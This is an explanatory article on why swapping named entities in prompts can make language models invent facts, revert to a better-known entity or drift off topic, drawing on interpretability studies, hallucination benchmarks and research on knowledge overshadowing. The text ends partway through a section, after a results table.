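# Why replacing entities in a prompt can cause hallucinated or off-topic model responses, and how to detect them

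## What entity replacement is and how the answer can go wrong

Entity replacement means changing one or more of the specific things named in a prompt while keeping the rest of the wording. A prompt is the text a person gives to a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in reply. For example, replacing one novel's title with another in a question about its author creates a pair of prompts, the original and the replaced. Ideally, the answer changes exactly as much as the facts require. But the model sometimes makes up an author, names the first novel's author, or changes the subject, and these replies can read as smoothly as correct ones. Researchers usually classify such failures as hallucination, which *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines as output that looks credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the material it was meant to follow.

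In language processing, a named entity is roughly anything that a proper name can refer to, such as a person or a place. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives this definition and notes that the term is commonly extended to dates, times and prices. The wider sense is more useful for replacement, since changing a year can disrupt an answer as much as changing a name. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around replaced entities, sorted into 14 types that include awards, laws, products and numbers. Every replacement stays within its type, because replacing a university with a newspaper can leave a fluent sentence that no longer makes sense.

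### Why people do it

One reason to replace entities is to test robustness. A model that answers correctly about a famous subject may be relying on the text in the prompt or on what it learned in training. To find out which, Tighidet and colleagues took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every document with invented entities in place of the real ones. The steps needed to reach an answer stay the same, so a lower score suggests that the model relied partly on familiarity with the original entities. All nine models scored lower on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced entities. The templates used to make these versions also provide synthetic data. They yielded 12,000 question pairs and can generate new ones, which helps when a model may have been trained on the published test.

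Other researchers replace entities to study a model's internal activity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared this activity on pairs of questions that differ in a single slot, to look for the pattern that goes with declining to answer. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced SLIB with JDeveloper in a question about who developed the software, to test how far the resulting internal change would reproduce the effect of the same swap in a different question.

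In everyday use, privacy tools like the one in *SurrogateShield* (2026) replace real names and numbers in a prompt with plausible fakes before it leaves the user's machine, then restore the real ones in the reply. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) tested cruder substitutes, such as numbered labels. Bias auditors change only a name that hints at sex or ethnicity and compare the replies. Someone hiding a client's name hopes the advice will stay the same, but someone who asks who wrote a novel and then swaps the title expects a different author.

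### Where an answer comes from

A model can answer from parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, or from contextual knowledge, which the prompt states. If someone asks "Who wrote the 1847 novel *Jane Eyre*?", the author's name has to come from parametric knowledge, because the prompt states only that *Jane Eyre* is a novel from 1847. If the prompt also includes an encyclopedia entry on the novel, the name is available from both sources, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests this by pairing each question with two texts, only one of which contains the key information. A model that relies only on the text should answer when the information is there and reply that it doesn't know when it is missing. If it also answers correctly when the information is missing, that answer may well have come from parametric knowledge.

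A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and the text so far, picks one, and repeats. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) points out that accuracy is not the direct goal of this procedure.

### One question in five versions

The question about *Jane Eyre* can carry most of the distinctions that matter.

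| Version | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Who wrote the 1847 novel *Jane Eyre*? | Charlotte Brontë. |
| Another well-known entity | Who wrote the 1847 novel *Wuthering Heights*? | Emily Brontë. |
| An obscure real entity | Who wrote the 1847 novel *The Macdermots of Ballycloran*? | Anthony Trollope. Failing that, an admission that the model does not know. |
| An invented entity | Who wrote the 1847 novel *Starlight Reverie*? | I know of no 1847 novel with that title. |
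| A changed number | Who wrote the 1947 novel *Jane Eyre*? | Charlotte Brontë, though the novel came out in 1847. |

All three real novels date from 1847, so the title can change while the rest of the question stays true. *Starlight Reverie* comes from Itai and colleagues, who contrasted it with *Pride and Prejudice* in a pair of questions about authorship.

The second version is a fair test, though it looks trivial, because the two novels were published in the same year and their authors share a surname. The answer to the third depends on what the model has learned. Trollope's first novel is a real book whose author can be looked up, so "I don't know" would be an honest answer but not a very helpful one.

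The invented title belongs to no real novel, so the question has no correct answer to find. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a collection of more than 60,000 made-up terms and names. Marking is simple because any information a model gives about something that does not exist is a hallucination by definition. Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, gave such information in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. "Who wrote the novel…" is like the second question because it assumes the novel exists.

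Changing the number in the *Jane Eyre* question instead gives it a false premise, an untrue claim built into its wording. The book still exists and Charlotte Brontë still wrote it, so a good reply answers the question and corrects the claim. But not every changed number creates a false premise. Itai and colleagues use a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, and changing 2006 to 1967 makes it about another real film with the same title. The wording doesn't show which of these has happened, so whoever makes the replacement has to know.

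### Naming the outcomes

Six labels cover what can come back.

- A *correctly adapted answer* is right for the replaced prompt. "Emily Brontë" is one, in reply to the question about *Wuthering Heights*.
- An *invented fact* is a claim that neither the prompt nor the world supports. For example: "*Starlight Reverie* was the only novel of Eliza Thornbury, a Whitby schoolteacher."
- A *reverted answer* treats the original entity, or a better-known one, as if the question had been about that. "Charlotte Brontë", in reply to the question about *The Macdermots of Ballycloran*, is a reverted answer.
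- An *off-topic answer* does not address the question at all: "The 1840s were a remarkable decade for the English novel, and lending libraries did much to widen its readership."
- An *omission or refusal* leaves out part or all of what a good answer would contain, as when a model meets the question about *Wuthering Heights* with "I'm afraid I have no information about that book."
- A *legitimately changed answer* differs from the answer to the original prompt because the replacement changed what is true. The model names Charlotte Brontë before the swap and "Emily Brontë" after it, and both times it is right.

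The first and last labels overlap, but correct adaptation describes a single reply, while legitimate change describes the difference between two. A checker that only compares the text of two replies will report a legitimate change as a difference and may flag it as an error. A correct adaptation can also leave the answer unchanged, as in the 1947 version, where the author stays the same. Tighidet and colleagues deal with this by deciding in advance how a model should respond to each question. Some questions have *variant* answers, which should change with the entities, and some have *invariant* answers, which should not. The rest call for a refusal because the document lacks the information.

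Refusals also have to be judged against the question. "I don't know that novel" is the right response to a question about *Starlight Reverie*, a tolerable one for *The Macdermots of Ballycloran* and a failure for *Jane Eyre*. Itai and colleagues, who call withholding an answer abstention, therefore use two scores. The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that refused every question would have a perfect abstention rate and the worst possible over-abstention rate.

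Omissions can be slight. A model that answers the 1947 question with only "Charlotte Brontë" names the right author but doesn't correct the false date. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the check is for, and it is better to decide that before reading the replies.

Reverted answers are also a problem because nobody can recognise one with certainty without knowing the original prompt. Xu and colleagues sort hallucinations into 11 types, including made-up entities, made-up claims about real entities, contradictions of the input and omissions. They classify each output against its own task, so "Charlotte Brontë wrote *The Macdermots of Ballycloran*" would probably be classified as an error of factual recall, and anyone trying to find out why the model failed would miss the link to the original question. Reverted answers may be uncommon, at least where the prompt includes a document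 to work from. When the models that Tighidet and colleagues tested got reasoning questions about the invented documents wrong, they gave the answer from the original document in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases.

The border between reverted and off-topic answers is also less sharp than the labels suggest. Cossio illustrates a category for replies irrelevant to the prompt with a conversation about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, in which the model first names Adam Silver and then switches to "Stern". That reply is still about the NBA commissioner but names another holder of the post, which puts it closer to a reverted answer. A useful rule is to treat a reply as an entity error if it would be a sensible answer to the same question about some other entity, and as off-topic if it would not. One reply can also fit two labels, for instance by crediting Trollope's novel to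 Charlotte Brontë and then describing the Irish holiday on which she supposedly wrote it.

### True of the world and true to the text

Suppose someone replaces the author's name throughout an encyclopedia entry on *Jane Eyre* with Anthony Trollope's, then pastes the entry above a question about who wrote the novel. The answer "Anthony Trollope" is faithful, because the supplied text supports it, but not factual, because it isn't true of the world. If the model ignores the text and gives the reverted answer, "Charlotte Brontë", its answer is factual but unfaithful.

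In ordinary use, too, a claim can be true without being supported by the passages a model was given. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave four small models 76 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages, and split the answers into single claims. About nine in ten claims were true, but the passages failed to support between 55% and 65% of all claims, depending on the model. The prompt had told the models to draw equally on the passages and their own knowledge, so these figures overstate how much models go beyond the passages without that instruction. Even so, checking for support can be a poor substitute for checking truth, because a checker that flagged every unsupported claim in this study would have flagged mostly true ones.

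Researchers disagree about how to define hallucination. Fadeeva and colleagues use the word only for false claims, so a true statement doesn't count even if the supplied text doesn't contain it. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality and judges part of hallucination against the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews the definitions and points out a practical difference. Judging factuality requires an outside source of truth, but you can find a mismatch between a reply and the evidence the model was supposed to use by comparing the two.

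Whether to judge the answer to a replaced prompt by factuality or faithfulness depends mostly on what the prompt contains. Factuality is the test when the prompt is only a question, but if it includes an altered document and an instruction to answer from it, the test is faithfulness to that document, and a true answer can be wrong. For example, if the prompt only asks who wrote the invented book *Starlight Reverie*, a model that answers "Eliza Thornbury" has made up a fact. If the prompt also includes a paragraph stating that Eliza Thornbury wrote the book, the same answer is correct.

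## Why an unfamiliar name can lead a model to invent facts

If someone asks who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*, a model may respond that the book is unfamiliar, or it may name an author. One explanation is that the model first detects whether a name is familiar, and the result influences whether it answers or declines. Researchers have traced parts of this process inside several models, though it seems to be reversed in at least one small model.

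### From the name to the reply

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. On this account, the model forms a reply about a named thing in four steps.

1. The early layers combine the tokens of the name, so that the numbers at its last token stand for the whole name.
2. By the middle layers, part of this activity differs between names the model has facts about and names it does not.
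3. If the name is familiar, the signal holds back a tendency to decline, and later layers fetch facts about the entity. If the name is unfamiliar, the tendency to decline stays in force.
4. The model writes its first words, which either begin an answer or begin a refusal.

The model invents a fact when the name registers as familiar but there is no fact to fetch.

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a mix of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to something recognisable in the text, and researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's reply changes.

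Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used them to look for a familiarity signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between. They then gave each feature a separation score, here for detecting known entities:

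*separation = share of known entities on which the feature is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active*

A score of 1 would mean the feature was active on every known entity and on no unknown one. For features that detect unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best of them, in the middle layers, worked for all four kinds of entity. A small edit to a name could activate the unknown-entity feature. It was active on "Michael Joordan", the altered film title "20 Angry Men" and the altered Beatles song title "Turquoise Submarine". Entity replacement produces names like these.

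A feature can track familiarity without affecting the reply, so the researchers also changed the features directly. When they turned up the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some before. The same change made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although in one example the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write the unknown-entity pattern. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and Llama.

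The features also affect whether facts reach the answer. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and in Gemma some of the later heads move facts from the last token of the name to where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers turned up the unknown-entity feature, attention to the name dropped, even for famous names. Turning up the known-entity feature raised it. So an unfamiliar name seems both to make a refusal more likely and to weaken the route by which facts reach the answer. If the model answers anyway, it may have little information beyond the kind of answer the question calls for.

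### Familiar names without facts

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, or group of connected features, is on by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which switch the circuit off, and the model answers. A question about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves the circuit on, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

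The same thing can happen without any interference. Anthropic found that the known-entity features may activate when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That switches off the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer it has no basis for. The work is detailed and gives good evidence that such misfires occur, but it is too narrow to show how often. By Anthropic's own account, the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human work.

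This account suggests that the riskiest replacement may be a name the model recognizes but knows little about. For example, a model might have learned the title *The Macdermots of Ballycloran* from lists of Victorian novels without learning who wrote it. It could then recognize the title and answer anyway, whereas it might decline to answer about the unknown *Starlight Reverie*. Nobody has tested this on these two titles, but the possibility is a reason to try obscure real entities as well as invented ones.

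Asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor way to find out. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew particular players, films, cities and songs, and it leaned towards "Yes" even for entities whose facts it had got entirely wrong.

Invented names can also become familiar. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg made up a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies about it, Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Several popular chatbots then treated it as a real diagnosis for sore, itchy eyes, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Anyone who reuses invented names from a published test should first check what has since appeared online about them.

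### A small model that answers by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found a different arrangement in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Kazei uses *confabulation* to mean a confident wrong answer where the model does not detect the error. Kazei tested Qwen and two other small models on 784 factual questions, which covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended.

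Qwen answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All the refusals came on questions about later events. It answered all 153 questions about obscure facts and got 102 of them wrong. Since nearly every question about later events names a year, Kazei concludes that the apparent date triggers refusal more than any sign that the model lacks the fact. If that is right, replacing 1968 with 2025 in a question could turn an invented answer into a refusal, even though the model knows neither answer. But the date can't fully explain the refusals, because Qwen also attempted 341 of the questions about later events. Its internal activity just before the reply predicted whether a failure would be a refusal or a wrong answer 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best prediction from the question alone.

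Kazei then searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for those associated with refusing or confabulating. Several were associated with refusing, including one that was active on every refusal and promotes the word "As", which opens Qwen's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff". This feature was also active on 49% of the wrong answers, so its activity alone doesn't indicate a refusal. Kazei found no comparable features for confabulation. The features most typical of wrong answers were related to topic, phrasing and formatting.

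Kazei also pushed Qwen's internal activity in the direction of refusal. A strong enough push made nearly all of 30 previously wrong replies open like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal activity had about the same result. Pushing in the opposite direction changed up to 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left most correct answers intact. In this model, then, the signal controls how the reply opens but not whether the model has the fact.

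Kazei takes this to mean that Qwen attempts an answer by default and declines only when something triggers it, the reverse of what the earlier researchers found in Gemma and Claude. In both Qwen and Claude, however, an invented answer comes from the ordinary answering process without a fact to support it, so neither account needs a separate confabulation feature.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the questions. Ferrando and colleagues compared entities the model knew with entities it did not. Kazei compared refusals with wrong answers, and many of the wrong answers concerned familiar things. A typical question was who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger). The Oscars appear in every model's training data, so a model that declines by default might well get this wrong too. Qwen could also have a signal for unfamiliar names that has little influence on whether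 it declines, and a search for features that separate refusals from wrong answers could easily miss it. Kazei also searched only one dictionary at one layer, and that dictionary reproduced only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

Whether a model declines or answers by default may also depend on its training. Kazei tested Llama 3.2 3B on the same questions, and it declined 97.5% of the later-event questions it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined about 37%. Meta describes a training stage that teaches Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen and Gemma. But these models differ in many other ways, and a clean test would train the same model with and without that stage. All the models Kazei studied have 4 billion parameters or fewer. Someone checking a different model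 can't assume either default and would need to test it with some invented names.

### How often models invent facts about things that do not exist

Published hallucination rates for individual models range from 1% to 100%, partly because the studies count different things. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) asked models for code that uses nonexistent software. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) planted an invented medical detail in descriptions of patients, and *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) did something similar in orthodontics. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real facts, but its hallucination rate is widely visible and easy to confuse with the others. The company Artificial Analysis runs the test and publishes current scores.

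| Work | What counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasu and colleagues | Replies that treat the nonexistent software as real, even with a warning | All replies to such requests | 61% for the largest models, 88% for the smallest |
| Omar and colleagues | Replies that elaborate on the invented detail | All replies, since every case contains one | 50% to 82%, depending on the model |
| Allaf and Ozcan | Replies with any unsupported element, including a citation that could not be verified | All replies, including those to questions with nothing invented in them | 89.8% |
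| Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers | Wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted | 4% for the lowest-scoring model |

#### Invented software

Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 270 impossible requests. Many of the requests named a plausible but nonexistent package, a bundle of code that programmers install by name. Another 91 control requests were impossible requests with a small edit that made them possible, such as replacing the invented package with a real one, so each pair works much like an original prompt and its replacement. The models wrongly refused a control request in only one of 1,547 replies, which shows that they were not too cautious and had plenty of room to refuse more often.

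One request was about "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Of the 17 models, 16 failed on this request. Such inventions are a security risk because an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

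Larger models were much better at spotting theoretical impossibilities, such as an algorithm that would break a proven limit. The hallucination rate on these fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of 80 billion or more. For plausible nonexistent entities, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can learn a proven limit once and apply it to new cases, but spotting an invented package requires information about which names are missing from a huge catalogue. Size wasn't the only difference between the models, since the researchers ran those of up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form and the larger ones at full precision.

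How often models invented content also depended on the kind of name. They did so for 94% of requests involving nonexistent JavaScript packages and 63% of those involving nonexistent Python packages, but for only 14% of requests that misspelled a real package. For a misspelling, using the real package without mentioning the error counted as correct. *Dotenv-vault-lite* has no obvious correction, and it is made of parts that programmers would recognise. Those parts may make the name seem familiar to the models, or the models may simply attempt an answer by default. Dasu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so their results fit both explanations.

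Wording may also matter. The rate was 64% when the request presented the task as routine work on internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so other differences between the requests could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is consistent with Jung and Gonen's finding that models invent more when a question presupposes that the thing exists.

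The figures are based on one reply per request, judged by another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 replies. The study included no closed commercial models. One open model, MiniMax-M3, did far better than the rest of its size group, inventing content for 31% of the requests about plausible nonexistent entities. But it also reached its output limit without answering on 28 of 361 prompts, so its caution sometimes meant giving no reply.

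#### Invented medicine

Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, had physicians check them, and put one made-up laboratory test, clinical sign or disease in each. The inventions included a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". All six models tested treated the false detail as real in at least half of their replies. According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, the replies described the invented Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

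The researchers then added a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* reports that the average hallucination rate fell from 66% to 44%. The warning didn't identify the false detail, yet in many cases it stopped the models from elaborating on it. This suggests that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures.

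Allaf and Ozcan's results show how much a hallucination rate can depend on what is counted. They put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, and 45 of the questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent brace or measurement. Of the 500 replies, 449 (89.8%) had at least one unsupported element. Most of the unsupported elements were citations that an automatic search of two databases could not confirm. Only 65 replies (13.0%) contained an error that Allaf and Ozcan judged could change a patient's treatment.

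Only 225 of the 500 replies were to questions containing an invented entity, so neither percentage measures how often the models treated one as real. Of those 225 replies, 98 described an invented device. That is 44%, although the study reports it as 19.6% of all replies. Even 44% may be too low, because some of the 45 questions contained invented people or journals instead of devices.

The two studies also score hedged replies differently. If a model says that a product may not exist but then explains at length how to use it, Dasu and colleagues count the reply as a hallucination. Allaf and Ozcan do not count it as describing an invented device, because they count only replies of at least 500 characters that express no doubt. A difference between the two studies' results could therefore come from the scoring rather than from a difference between medicine and software.

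#### The AA-Omniscience rate

AA-Omniscience began as 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. All of them have real answers, so the test measures whether a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

*hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)*

The rate doesn't count correct answers, so it can give surprising results. For example, two models might each answer 10 out of 100 questions wrongly. If the first gets 60 right and declines 30, its rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If the second gets 20 right and declines 70, its rate is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. The second model's rate is half the first's, but when it answers, it is wrong one time in three, compared with one in seven for the first. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong would have a rate of 5 ÷ 5,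 or 100%.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly. In April the lowest rate was 17%, according to Artificial Analysis, but the company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A model can also have a low rate without being capable. In June, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

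If every question is about something invented, no answer can be correct. If no reply counts as partial either, the formula reduces to the number of made-up answers divided by the number of questions, much as in the software study. But the 4% comes from questions about real facts, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini 4 Argon would invent an author for *Starlight Reverie*.

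## Why familiar wording can pull the answer towards another entity or question

Even a model with good knowledge of the new entity can answer about a different one, because the rest of the wording usually appears with something better known. For example, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Qwen model, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The words "machine learning" influenced the answer more than "African" did. Replacing an entity can cause the same problem, since it puts an unusual word where the training data often had another.

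### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang and colleagues call this *knowledge overshadowing*. It involves two facts in the training data, one more common than the other, whose prompts have some *shared tokens* but also their own *distinguishing tokens*. In the *Jane Eyre* example, the shared tokens are "Who wrote the 1847 novel", and the distinguishing tokens are the titles. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt combines the shared tokens with the rarer title, *The Macdermots of Ballycloran*, and the model still produces the common fact's answer, "Charlotte Brontë", called the *dominant output*. This is a reverted answer with the added condition that the right fact was in the training data.

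The researchers measure it with a relative rate:

*R = share of rarer prompts that get the dominant output ÷ share of common prompts that get it*

The division accounts for models that have not fully learned even the common fact. If a model answers "Charlotte Brontë" to 90% of the common prompts and 45% of the rarer ones, R is 45/90, or 50%.

One of their examples is close to an ordinary entity replacement. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, the famous phrase "scaling laws" influenced the answer more than the rest of the title, and the model named Kaplan, an author of a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws.

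Much the same team had introduced the idea a year earlier in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They used OLMo because its training data is public, so they could count how often each combination appeared in it. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein. By their count, the affirmative wording was only about 1.6 times as common as the negated one, so the imbalance doesn't have to be large.

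### What makes the pull stronger

To measure the effect under control, the 2025 team trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They varied one of three quantities at a time:

- *Relative popularity (P)* is the number of training examples of the common fact divided by the number of the rarer one. It ran from 2 to 100.
- *Relative length (L)* is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un", one token out of seven is distinguishing, so L is 7.
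- *Model size (S)* is the number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion.

In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity. For popularity, the formula is:

*R = α log(P ÷ P₀)*

Here α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Under this formula, going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much to the error rate as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The formulas for length and size have the same form. Each line must flatten eventually, because the error rate can't exceed 100%. Within the range they tested, Zhang and colleagues used these lines to predict how often models would err after further training on invented facts in ordinary English. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate.

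In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models on invented events and then asked them when each event happened. As the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1, R rose from 45.7% to 70.5% for Llama 2 7B, and from 16.5% to 26.3% for Pythia 410M, a much smaller model.

Prompt length matters because people often replace just one word in a long prompt. When the 2025 team asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When they described the whole apparatus and again changed only the cat's condition to "dead", it answered 50%, the answer to the usual thought experiment. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the controlled tests.

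The evidence on model size is weaker. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, the rate at an imbalance of 100:1 was 95.8% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 88.2% for one with 1.4 billion. The amount of training also matters. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. The overshadowing rate often approached 100% early on and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began to overshadow sooner but also recovered faster, so a comparison of sizes can depend on when training stops. During recovery, some attention heads began to attend strongly to the distinguishing token. Larger training sets slowed recovery, which Huang and colleagues suggest is why overshadowing persists in large commercial models, though they tested only small ones.

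### When the model knows both facts

Popularity alone doesn't explain these errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions that each ask a model to choose between two similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately to check whether the model knew them.

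Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across four models, each tested with less and more thinking before the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking got both separate questions right for 76% of the items, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Such cases made up 61% of its errors. In every setting, the model had got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors, so complete ignorance was rare.

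In every setting, the models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more thinking, for instance, was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fame caused the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the pull comes from particular associations, such as that between a person and an award or institution. Avoiding very famous names when choosing a replacement may therefore not be enough to prevent these errors.

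Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated the errors. Six of the eight settings had none, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Tighidet and colleagues similarly found a low rate of reverted answers when the prompt included a document, although a document that contradicts what the model remembers is a different case.

### The latent-key account

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a model can choose wrongly even when it has learned the relevant facts. In their example, a model has to choose which of Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but *not* with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Both men are associated with the label, and the researchers suggest that the training data may link it more strongly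 to Clapton.

They call an association that the prompt can activate a *key*. It is latent because nobody can observe it directly. One key leads to the right answer and a competing key to the wrong one, and the odds depend on two ratios:

*P(right answer) ÷ P(wrong answer) ∝ [π(right key) ÷ π(wrong key)] × [P(wording | right key) ÷ P(wording | wrong key)]*

π is how common a key was in training. The other ratio compares how likely the question's wording is to occur with each key. Suppose the Clapton key is twice as common as the Stewart key, and the wording is three times as likely to occur with the Clapton key. If nothing else matters, the odds of the right answer are 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 to 6. The formula has no separate term for logic, so the word "not" helps only to the extent that it associates the wording more strongly with the Stewart key.

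The formula applies when each key, once active, reliably leads to its own answer. It also rests on two assumptions:

1. The fixed text around the question doesn't favour either key.
2. The strength of the link between wording and key in the model follows how often the two occurred together in training.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption follows from probability theory. The link to training frequency is hard to check in most commercial models because their makers keep the training data private.

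#### What happens when a keyword goes missing

Tong and colleagues tested the account on 454 wrong and 612 right responses from Llama 3.1 8B to ScientistQA questions. The model could supply both facts needed to answer each question. They looked in each question for keywords naming an award, a place of education, a field, an occupation or a position. They blanked out a keyword by replacing the numbers that represent it in the model with an average over the model's vocabulary, and left everything else unchanged. If the account is right, this should change how strongly the model favours one scientist over the other.

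Blanking out the keywords shifted the preference by an average of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale for wrong responses and 0.50 for right ones. Blanking out other words of the same length shifted it by 0.04 and almost zero, respectively. Keywords for education had the largest effect and those for occupation had the smallest. For wrong responses, the effect of occupation keywords could have been due to chance.

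The researchers also had the model describe each scientist and counted how often the keyword appeared. When the model had answered the question wrongly, the keyword appeared in 41% of its texts about the scientist whose profile contained it and in 8% of its texts about the other scientist. When it had answered correctly, the figures were 39% and 7%. Part of this gap reflects correct knowledge, since the keyword came from one scientist's profile.

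Strong associations are therefore just as common behind right answers as behind wrong ones, so a checker that flagged every answer that depended on a single keyword would flag many correct ones. Keywords pulled strongly in opposite directions more often in wrong responses, in 19.3% of keyword pairs compared with 13.7% for right ones. The gap is modest but larger than chance would explain.

Tong and colleagues tested whether these opposing keywords affect the answers. They took 91 questions that the model had got wrong and generated ten new answers to each under several conditions.

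| Keyword blanked out | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one supporting the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one supporting the right scientist | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

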